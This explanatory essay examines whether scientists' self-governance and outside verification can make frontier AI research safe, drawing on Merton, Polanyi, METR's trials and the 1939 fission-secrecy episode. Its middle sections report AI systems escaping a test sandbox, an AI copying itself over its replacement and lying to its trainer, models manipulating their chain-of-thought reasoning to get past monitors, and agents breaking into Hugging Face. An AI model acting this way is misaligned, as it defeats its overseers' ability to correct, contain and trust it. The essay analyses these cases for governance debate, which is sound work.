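# Can Scientists Be Trusted to Govern Frontier AI Research, and What Can Verification Add?

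## What does it mean for scientists to govern themselves, and what does verification add?

Frontier AI research is the work of building and studying the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, answer a medical question and draft a contract, whereas older AI programs each did a single job. Because the best systems keep improving, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Developers already have to guard these systems against malfunction, theft and criminal use, and many experts expect them to outperform people at most tasks within a few years.

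One proposal for setting limits on frontier AI research is to leave much of the decision to the scientists, who understand the work best and have long run many of their own affairs. The opposing view is just as old. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay on earlier technologies in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, argues that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn public trust.

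### Who does the research and who decides

Almost all of this work happens inside companies. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes 95 models from 2025 in its hand-picked list of notable AI models. Companies working alone produced 87 of them, and universities working alone produced one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, accounted for 19, Google for 12 and the Chinese group Alibaba for 11. The list is not complete, and not every notable model is a frontier model, but the models that took the most computing power to train also came from industry.

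The staff who run the experiments rarely have the final say on whether to train a larger model or release a finished one. Executives make those decisions, and above them, a board. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, distinguishes being "an authority" on a subject from being "in authority" over it. Sundaram applies this distinction to scientists and policymakers, but it fits a researcher and a chief executive equally well.

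Self-governance means rules for research that the researchers or their employers set, apply and enforce. Sundaram takes a wide view of governance as everything that shapes and steers a technology, including the training of students and the habits of a laboratory as much as any written code. That breadth is useful, but it makes it easy to confuse three levels of self-governance. The first is the individual researcher, whose conscience may lead them to refuse a project, raise an alarm or resign. The second is the profession, which has mostly unwritten norms and a few written rules. In 2020, for instance, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, one of the largest in AI, began requiring authors to discuss the ethics and likely social consequences of their work. The third is the company, which sets its own rules, such as a policy on the tests a model must pass before release. According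 to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading AI companies' industry body, internal teams typically assess risk under these policies by measuring what a new model can do and then evaluating the safeguards around it.

Enforcement works differently at each level. A researcher's conscience binds only that researcher. Colleagues can withhold respect, publication or a job offer, but AI researchers, unlike doctors, have no licence to lose, and no conference can stop a company from releasing a product. The company's management can stop a release, but it can also rewrite the company's policy. Good conduct at one level is therefore weak evidence of good conduct at another, because scrupulous researchers may work for firms that overrule them.

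### Norms and mutual criticism

The classic account of the professional level comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*. Merton wanted to know what obligations scientists feel beyond their technical methods. Nobody had codified these obligations, so he inferred four norms from scientists' customs, their writings and their indignation when a colleague violated them.

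Universalism is the norm that scientists judge a claim by impersonal standards, regardless of the author's nationality, religion or rank. By "communism" Merton meant common ownership of results, not the political doctrine. A discoverer earns recognition but almost no property rights, and has a duty to colleagues to publish in full. Merton's example of a violator is the eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish, who met with disapproval for not publishing important discoveries, even though he had nothing to gain by withholding them. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement on a claim until scientists have tested it against evidence and logic, even if churches, businesses or governments would prefer that they leave it alone.

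The remaining norm is disinterestedness, which scientists have a personal interest in following because their peers punish those who do not. Merton believed that fraud was very rare in science, which he attributed to "rigorous policing". Other experts can test a published result, so cheating seldom benefits the cheater. He did not think scientists were more selfless than other people, and he knew of no satisfactory evidence that they had better characters. Over time, however, scientists also internalize the norm, and it becomes part of what Merton called the "scientific conscience".

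Merton gave no figures for how rare fraud is, and later sociologists disputed how closely working scientists follow his norms. His argument still matters here because it makes honesty depend on checking by peers, so it gives no reason to expect honesty where peers cannot check. Merton himself wrote that scientists who deal mainly with laypeople have more to gain from evading the norms, and that experts begin to abuse their authority when qualified peers lose control over them.

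Self-government is harder in frontier AI because developers keep much of their work secret. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models on Stanford's list without their training code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer disclose the model size, amount of training data or length of training for several of their largest systems. Stanford HAI concludes that outside researchers have trouble reproducing results and checking safety claims. Developers have a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might itself help that person. But even secrecy with a good reason prevents peers from policing the work.

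Twenty years after Merton, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) described in *The Republic of Science* how scientists police one another without a central authority. He compared them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another. Each watches what the others have just fitted and looks for the next piece, and nobody directs them. Scientists maintain standards in a similar way. Each can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes neighbouring fields as well as their own, and these neighbourhoods overlap until they cover the whole. An astronomer never assesses a physician directly, but a chain of people with adjoining expertise connects them and keeps standards roughly equal across the fields between them. The resulting authority is "established between scientists, not above them", and it decides who gets a post, a grant or a place in a journal.

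Polanyi gave an example of its speed. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published experiments that would have upset much of atomic physics if they were right. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments, yet none believed them or thought them worth repeating, and they appear to have missed nothing by ignoring them.

As a defence of letting scientists govern dangerous research, this account has gaps that are visible in Polanyi's own text. Scientists in his republic judge a contribution by its plausibility, scientific value and originality, but not by the harm it might do to outsiders. He also thought it impossible to steer science towards public benefit. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, and the first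 atomic bomb exploded within months. Polanyi told the story to show that nobody can plan science around its applications, but it also shows that eminent scientists can fail to foresee danger. Finally, he expressly set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, and frontier AI research now takes place in industry. Colleagues inside an AI company do criticise one another's work, but they share an employer, a deadline and often a financial stake in the result, so they are far from being a chain of independent critics.

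### What trusting a researcher involves

Trusting someone involves more than predicting what they will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the usual conditions: the person who trusts accepts the risk of being let down, and relies on the other to be both competent at the task and willing to do it. Trust also tends to be limited to particular tasks, so one can trust a neighbour to water the plants without trusting them to mind the children.

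Philosophers disagree about what the willingness has to consist of. Annette Baier thought it was good will towards the person who trusts, which explained why we feel betrayed when someone breaks our trust but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. Russell Hardin thought self-interest could be enough, provided the trusted person wants to keep the relationship going and so takes the other's interests into account. Much of the public's reliance on AI companies looks like the kind Hardin described, and it lasts as long as the companies' incentives do. Trusting employees also requires that they be free to act on what they know and intend, which a salaried researcher may not be.

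Trust in AI researchers depends on their competence, their good will and their freedom to act, and any of these can fail on its own.

Competence can fail even in well-intentioned people. Before some frontier models were released, government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues cite these cases as evidence that outsiders catch problems insiders miss. Good will would fail if a company ran a safety test, disliked the result and left it out of its published report. Readers can seldom tell whether this has happened. Freedom fails when a safety team knows it needs more time but managers press it to narrow its tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues attribute this pressure to the commercial race among developers.

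The remedy depends on which of these has gone wrong. More expertise will not cure bad faith, and an ethics course will not help a researcher whose manager has already decided. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz (2020) observes that distrust of someone's competence may stay within one area of expertise. Distrust of their good will spreads further, since a person who slanted one result may have slanted others.

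### What verification checks

Verification means gathering independent evidence on whether a party does what it says. The wording varies by field. The Accountability Framework's *Verification* (2022), which addresses company commitments in general, defines the term as the checking and confirmation of information by people outside the operation being assessed. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power that went into a model. They use "evaluation" for measuring the characteristics of a system or organisation without a particular claim to confirm.

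In practice, a verifier breaks a large promise into small claims and checks each one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states might check one another's AI projects, calls the two sides the "Prover" and the "Verifier". To become confident that the Prover is complying, the Verifier confirms every claim on a list, such as the claim that all large-scale computing went to permitted uses. Punishing violations is a separate job from verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites but refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council.

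A party can fully keep a commitment and still do something dangerous. If a company promises to run ten tests before each release, an inspector can confirm that it ran all ten, but the model may still have a dangerous ability that none of them was designed to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes this point about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Inspectors could establish that a developer follows its safety case, at first perhaps by reading the code, but someone would still have to make the safety case good enough that following it leaves little risk.

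Verifying compliance and verifying safety therefore address different doubts. A compliance check mainly addresses doubts about good will and freedom to act, because it shows whether the promised work took place, even when managers would have liked to skip it. It reveals little about competence. To judge competence, someone has to examine the system itself and ask whether the promise was the right one. This is harder because the science of measuring AI risks is young, and the outside examiner may understand the risks as poorly as the developer does. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both jobs, and add that an audit needs a meaningful set of standards.

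### Checking without distrust

Trust can survive some precautions, though it is natural to hear a request for verification as an accusation. Some philosophy supports that reaction. Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car all the way, which no longer looks like trust. The same article accepts other precautions as compatible with trust, such as buying extra insurance before lending the car to a teenager.

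The car example also depends on friendship and secrecy. The public has no friendship with an AI company, and an audit that both sides have agreed to isn't secret. States with far more reason for suspicion have accepted verification. A panel of government experts that included American, Russian and Chinese officials agreed on a report about checking arms agreements, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published as *Verification in all its aspects* (2008). In the foreword, the Secretary-General describes trust among states as something that verification can build. The Cold War slogan "trust, but verify" expressed the same idea.

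Honest companies have their own reason to want verification. Suppose two companies both announce that they have thoroughly tested how useful a new model is to hackers. One spent three months on the testing and the other spent an afternoon. The announcements read alike, so customers and governments cannot tell the companies apart, and the careful company gets no credit for its extra work. Economists call this adverse selection. When buyers cannot see quality, sellers who provide it lose out to those who only claim it. Brundage and colleagues expect this to happen in frontier AI unless outsiders with access to confidential records can confirm what each company did. That confirmation would let the careful company prove its claim.

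That benefit depends on who takes part. Audits take time and money. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only conscientious developers volunteer, those developers bear an expense their rivals avoid, and the public remains exposed to the companies that stayed away.

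## Can experimentation and "do no harm" guide the development of AGI?

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. People who would trust scientists with this project usually do so because scientists test their ideas by careful experiment and accept a duty, borrowed from medicine, to do no harm.

### The case for letting scientists write the rules

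The technology executive Fadi Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, asks whom the public can trust to set limits on AI, and answers that it should be scientists. The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists know their own creations and understand better than most people how these might evolve.
2. Governments cannot write good rules at the speed of AI, and their laws stop at their borders. Chehadé thought the European Union's AI Act might be out of date before it took effect.
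3. Companies are racing one another for profit, so safety is a low priority for most of them.
4. Scientists have set limits on powerful technologies before, including nuclear weapons (through the Pugwash conferences), genetic engineering (at the Asilomar conference of 1975) and the internet.

Chehadé concludes that scientists should write the first draft of the rules. Companies would adopt it voluntarily, and governments would turn it into law only where they had to. The drafting group would have at most two dozen members, drawn from all the main AI countries and free of commercial and political pressure. Chehadé's model is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who left Google to speak openly about its dangers.

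The first and third premises are in tension. Most of the scientists who know the newest systems best work for the companies that Chehadé considers too conflicted to write the rules. Scientists who leave, as Hinton did, can speak more freely, but they soon fall behind on what the latest models can do because the companies are secretive. An independent panel would therefore need access to company systems, and under a voluntary scheme the companies would decide whether to grant it.

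Even insiders know less than the first premise suggests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed" and calls its study "largely an experimental science". OpenAI's large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them, and the results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. AI scientists may well understand these systems better than anyone else, but still not well enough to write the rules in advance. If so, a lot depends on how safely they can learn as they go.

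Sundaram makes a more modest case for scientists, arguing that people who worry about catastrophic technologies tend to overlook the culture of research because they see a choice between strict regulation and leaving science alone. Sundaram's example is the community biology laboratory, where people do biotechnology outside universities and companies. Sundaram interviewed members and found that these laboratories are stricter than outsiders often assume. Many make a code of ethics a condition of membership, screen applicants, and have people work in pairs or groups, which encourages them to discuss what they are doing. Members also have a strong incentive to look responsible, because a scandal would damage them all.

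These laboratories must also obey national biosafety law, so their good habits supplement outside rules. Sundaram does not claim that culture is enough, and points out that hierarchy can defeat it. A doctoral student in the natural sciences depends on a senior scientist for money, materials and direction, and so may be no freer to act on a concern than a company employee.

### Learning by building

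In 2010 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to the Singularity Institute, a group that warned about the dangers of AGI and had once employed him as head of research. He used the name "Scary Idea" for its central claim that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to make it safe. Goertzel accepted that nobody could rule this out, but he thought the Institute had no sound argument that it was almost certain. He also thought people would have to learn the ethics of AGI by building early systems and studying them.

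Goertzel restated the position in 2025, in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on the subject. Both are from the same organisation, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They think that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, as Hiscott (2025) explains in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. One of the Institute's older arguments was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about human beings. Goertzel agrees, but replies that nobody will pick a mind at random. He says developers will start from some version of human values and give the system the job of serving people, and that its early experience will shape it further. He adds that training already changes how language models behave, which suggests that machines can learn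 values.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because of Goertzel's own view of language models. He thinks they have the wrong architecture to become AGI, and he is building a different kind of system. If he is right, lessons about the values of language models may not apply to AGI.

The leading developers do expect a continuous path from current models to AGI, and they make a similar argument. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing weaker versions first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Its 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains why. OpenAI used to picture AGI as a sudden leap, which made it safest to treat each model with more caution than its abilities seemed to warrant. The company held back GPT-2 in 2019 for this reason. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, so it believes the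 way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI calls this "iterative deployment".

Other AI builders emphasize evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that they expected Yudkowsky and Soares's book to be full of evidence for the claim in its title and found that it was not. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle whether that claim is true. Nobody has yet built a superhuman AI of the kind the book describes, so neither side has direct evidence about one.

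### When is trial and error safe?

In the experimental method, developers build a limited system, watch what it does, correct what goes wrong, and use the lesson in a larger system. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, traces the idea to thinkers outside AI such as the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred piecemeal reform to revolution because people can learn from limited mistakes. The method can lead safely to AGI only if the failures along the way are small, visible, reversible and informative about the next system.

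OpenAI went through all four steps in 2026 with a model that could work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a limited group of staff used the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed. This is the company's own account, but it is a good example of the method working as its defenders say it does.

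The failures had small effects, although the model did get around the restrictions on its test environment and post some work on a public website. That work was a harmless improvement in how to train a small language model, but a more capable system that escaped its limits in the same way might do much worse. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that trial and error cannot work for dangers that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, because nobody would be left in a position to learn. His first man-made example is the 1945 test of the first atomic bomb, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that it could not have, but the only safe way to find out was to calculate the answer beforehand.

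Gradual progress helps with this problem, since weaker systems will usually fail first, but does not remove it. Even when a series of models improves by small steps on every test, one of those steps can give a model the ability to disable its monitor.

A failure must also be visible, and a capable system may hide it. Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, described an experiment in which an AI system learned from its files that a newer version was about to replace it. It planned to copy itself over the new version, did so, and then told the human trainer that it did not know what had happened. The researchers could tell this was false because they could read the reasoning the system had written out. OpenAI has relied mainly on this written reasoning, or "chain of thought", to monitor how its models behave in unfamiliar situations. Pachocki now reports that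 the company can rely on it less and less, because the models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down.

Managers can easily reverse a failure while a model stays inside the company, because they can switch off access, but this gets harder after release. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, other people can remove the safety training and the developer cannot recall the copies. Social effects are slower but can be just as hard to reverse. In 1980 David Collingridge described what van de Poel calls the "control dilemma," in which people can easily change a technology early on, before they know what it will do to society, but depend on it by the time they know. A company that waits for such effects to appear may find it hard to withdraw the product because its customers rely on it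 and the company relies on the revenue.

The least certain assumption is that lessons from one system will apply to the next. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they ran into the limits of their environment, but the long-running model kept trying until it found a way through. Tests that suited the earlier models missed this new behaviour. Lessons can also fail to transfer between settings. AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (a University of Sydney article also mentions the incident). Pachocki notes that the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned elsewhere. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and thinks it unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI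 similarly cautioned that insights from earlier models are useful but "not definitive" for later ones.

The gap matters most when an AI becomes able to overpower its overseers. All earlier evidence comes from systems that could not have done so, and an AI that behaves well in that position may behave quite differently later.

Trial and error is therefore a sound way to deal with frequent, limited failures, such as a model ignoring an instruction in a long task. The case for relying on it against loss of control is much weaker, because that danger threatens all four conditions. OpenAI's chief scientist reports that two of them, visibility and transfer, are becoming harder to meet or remain poorly understood.

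Van de Poel lists sixteen conditions for responsible experiments with new technology. A company can meet some of them on its own, for instance by monitoring the results and scaling up gradually, but others need outsiders. Van de Poel wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment, and the people affected to have a say in it and be able to withdraw. The conditions also require a "possibility and willingness" to stop. OpenAI showed both when it paused, but the model had no paying customers at that stage.

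### Evidence that arrives too late

Experiments take time, and the systems may change before the results are in. A 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence compared science to a court of law, where strict rules exclude some good evidence. Science trades speed for reliability. In 1896, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus emerged. Researchers may not have that much time to reach a consensus on AI.

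The essay illustrates the problem with a trial by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR wanted to know how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers. In its first study, with data from February to June 2025, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first study.

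This time the design broke down because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. In a survey, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made matters worse.

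The missing tasks were largely the ones where AI would have helped most. Among developers from the first study, tasks took 18% less time with AI, and among new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how large. So the trial failed partly because developers found the tools too useful to give up, and that usefulness was roughly what the trial was meant to measure. Working time is also easier to study than whether a model would help to overthrow its makers, which nobody can test in a randomised trial.

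METR's handling of the failure also counts in favour of scientific norms. METR published the results, explained in which direction they were probably wrong, and described other designs, such as shorter, more intensive experiments. The Planned Obsolescence essay also supports keeping strict standards of evidence. Its author expects that looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI rules, and hopes that a consensus on AI risk could form faster than the consensus on climate change did, since researchers now have thousands of examples of misbehaving AI agents to study.

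When good evidence comes late, developers have to decide how to act without it. In 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's statement on safety, saying it subtly tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI also promises in the statement to act before risks fully materialise. Bengio would put the burden of proof on the developer. He argues that a harm of extreme severity and unknown probability calls for precaution, and compares AI with engineering the atmosphere, which scientists hold back from because they cannot yet show with their models that it would do more good than harm.

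### From the doctor's oath to the programmer's code

Doctors have promised to keep their patients from harm since the Hippocratic Oath of ancient Greece, but medicine no longer leaves "do no harm" to the experimenter's conscience. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Second World War in response to Nazi experiments on human beings, required researchers to obtain consent, avoid unnecessary injury and be ready to stop any experiment on people. The Declaration of Helsinki and the American regulations known as the Common Rule later added review by an ethics committee.

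Scientists in other fields have borrowed the oath more readily than they have borrowed the committee. Sundaram describes a climate oath by the group Scientists for Global Responsibility, whose signatories promise to take action in their work and private lives and to speak out in public. Many established scientists are uneasy about voicing their worries alone, and a joint pledge makes it easier. In 2018 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed an oath for AI practitioners, modelled on a modern version of the medical oath.

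Computing also has written codes. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in the field, adopted its first in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. Avoiding harm is one of the code's general principles. As Kremer notes in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, professional bodies have historically used such codes partly to convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the ACM approved jointly with the IEEE Computer Society, warns that aspirations without details can become "high sounding but empty".

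The duty to do no harm settles cases in which someone can foresee an injury and has no good excuse for causing it, but most disputes about AGI are not like this. The duty does rule out hiding a dangerous test result, and it gives an employee a reason to refuse a harmful order.

Van de Poel points out that any new technology might cause harm that nobody can foresee, so a rule against causing any harm would forbid every new technology. He replaces it with a duty to prevent harm as far as is reasonable and to stop or change course if harm occurs. Medicine can ask each patient to accept a risk, but this does not work for a danger that everyone shares, because requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto.

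Delay can also do harm. If AI speeds up the discovery of new treatments, some patients will die because of a year's delay. The duty to do no harm, as usually stated, includes no rule for weighing those deaths against the risks of going faster. A society can still go ahead after waiting a year, but it cannot recover from an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. This favours waiting when the risk is serious and the wait would reduce it, but gives little reason for a delay in which nobody learns anything.

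The hardest disputes are about the belief that someone worse will build AGI anyway. Goertzel fears that alarm about AI would drive development underground, to the least scrupulous developers, or leave it to a small elite. Pachocki recalls that OpenAI sought far more computing power because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He also thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other people's AI, though he warns against using it to excuse recklessness.

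Such a belief may be true, but it justifies taking part only if the rival is likely to succeed at about the same time and with worse results. The careful developer's work must also do more to make the outcome safer than to speed up the race. Developers can seldom show any of this, and they have an interest in believing it. Every laboratory can also make the same argument about the others, so all of them keep going while sincerely believing that they are preventing harm.

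### Does a code of ethics change what developers do?

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States, each with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was built on the ACM code, and gave them a short version of the code and a link to the full text.

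All of them then read eleven short scenarios, most of them adapted from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online. The scenarios covered topics such as collecting users' data, reporting a problem and being honest with a customer. For each one, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, so a consistent difference between the groups' answers would have suggested that the code had an effect.

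The study found no statistically significant difference on any scenario between participants who had seen the code of ethics and those who had not, among either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's engineers programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 chose to write the cheating software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

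The study was small enough to miss a modest effect, and it measured what people said they would do, not what they did. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested what a code adds to a general appeal, not how it compares with saying nothing about ethics. Participants read the code only once, so the result doesn't tell us much about the effect of years of professional training. In other fields, several studies have found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, while others have found no effect. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a written code will restrain AI developers by itself.

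Knowing about a real case may have worked better. Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them chose to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so students who follow the news may differ in other ways from those who don't. McNamara and colleagues suggest that concrete cases may teach developers more than principles do. The Volkswagen case itself is a reason not to rely on that, though. Engineers there understood what the software was for and raised objections with their managers, but they did not take their concerns to the authorities, and the cars went on sale.

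### "Technically sweet" problems

The appeal of a technical problem can bend a scientist's judgement, just as money can. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it. Hinton used to paraphrase him when people challenged him about the dangers of AI during his time at Google. He no longer does, and The Irish Times reported in 2024 that he admits he did not take ethical concerns seriously enough there. He now thinks scientists need protection from themselves.

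This is awkward for Chehadé, who names Hinton as the model of an independent scientist. Chehadé would shield the drafting group from profit and politics, but that would not protect its members from their own fascination with a problem. Such fascination also affects the experimental method, since a researcher who badly wants to see what the next system can do has a reason to find the last one's results reassuring.

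The philosopher Heather Douglas traces this to what she calls the "old social contract for science", which she criticised in an interview with The Irish Times. That contract separated basic research from its applications, freed basic researchers from responsibility for what followed, and gave them public money regardless of how industry used their discoveries. Douglas wants clear minimum standards of responsibility instead, chiefly "don't make the world worse". She wants the scientists who promote generative AI to show that it is beneficial, and sees no reason why society could not shut it down if they fail. Her standard does not resolve the disputes about delay and rivals, but it shifts the burden of proof to the developer.

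Defenders of scientists reply that regulators and politicians have motives of their own, and Chehadé notes that governments want AI for surveillance and war. Scientists can also change their minds in public, even to their own disadvantage, as Hinton and Bengio did. Bengio had been a strong advocate of AI. Researchers also ran the experiments that showed AI systems deceiving their trainers.

This is a good reason to keep scientists closely involved, but these changes of mind came late. Bengio had read the arguments about AI safety years earlier and did not take them seriously until after the release of ChatGPT, when he began to think about the future of his children and grandchild. He says that academics find it very hard to accept that scientific advances can do harm. A system of rules cannot depend on scientists changing their minds in time, or on the person in charge being one of those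 who do.

Even persuading scientists of the risks may not be enough to slow their research. Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants shared safety requirements enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. He does not claim that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, but OpenAI still directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way for the company to stay at the frontier.

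## What happened when scientists restrained dangerous research themselves?

In 1939 a few physicists tried to stop their colleagues from publishing what they had learned about splitting uranium. The attempt failed partly because of the worry that somebody else would go ahead anyway, which also arises in AI research. Biologists have since tried to restrain research on gene splicing, bird flu, human embryo editing and, most recently, a form of life that nobody can yet make.

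### The fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped from the Nazis to England, saw the danger before anyone had discovered nuclear fission. In 1933 he began looking for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron could break into an atom and make it give off two more neutrons, those might break into two more atoms, and so on, in a chain reaction. As Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented the idea to control its use and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another.

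Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic about the plan. They thought, correctly, that the reactions Szilard had in mind would not work. They also suspected that he had taken out the patent to make money, and believed that secrecy would corrupt science by shielding results from open criticism. These last two objections resemble Merton's norms of disinterestedness and common ownership, so norms meant to keep scientists honest also made secrecy harder.

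The problem became urgent in January 1939, when news reached New York, where Szilard then lived, that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus in two (fission). Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

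On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the rival group in Paris. He warned that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own uranium work, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

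By then the Columbia group had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

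At the end of March, Szilard and his friends cabled a workable scheme to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who had made a discovery first. The journals would not print the papers until it was safe, and cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a group doing similar work in Washington promised support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted both that a bomb was feasible and that secrecy would work, but he agreed to help.

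Joliot refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, put this down to a letter that had appeared in the Physical Review before all the Americans had joined. Weart found more reasons in the recollections of Joliot's team:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle.
- The French doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group.
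- If others published first, the French might lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power.
- Manuscripts passing among four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists already understood why chain reactions mattered.
- A bomb seemed remote, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating out the rare form of uranium that would make one practical.

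An American news release had also misled them into thinking that a group in Washington had already announced their discovery. In early April Joliot cabled, "my opinion is to publish now", and the Columbia physicists released their papers too.

Several of these reasons concerned what other people would do. A pact against publishing is easy to monitor, since any physicist can check the journals for violations, but by then the result is already public. The physicists had no way to punish anyone who broke the pact or to compensate those who had kept it.

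On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research soon began in both countries.

### Why secrecy worked a year later

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its government let physicists decide whether to publish. In April 1940 an admiral suggested to Szilard that scientists working on uranium might censor themselves.

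Szilard had already asked the Physical Review to hold his own paper on how to build a nuclear reactor. He also persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard knew that he was asking the most of scientists who had not yet made a reputation, and he suggested a fund to pay young physicists who gave up publications.

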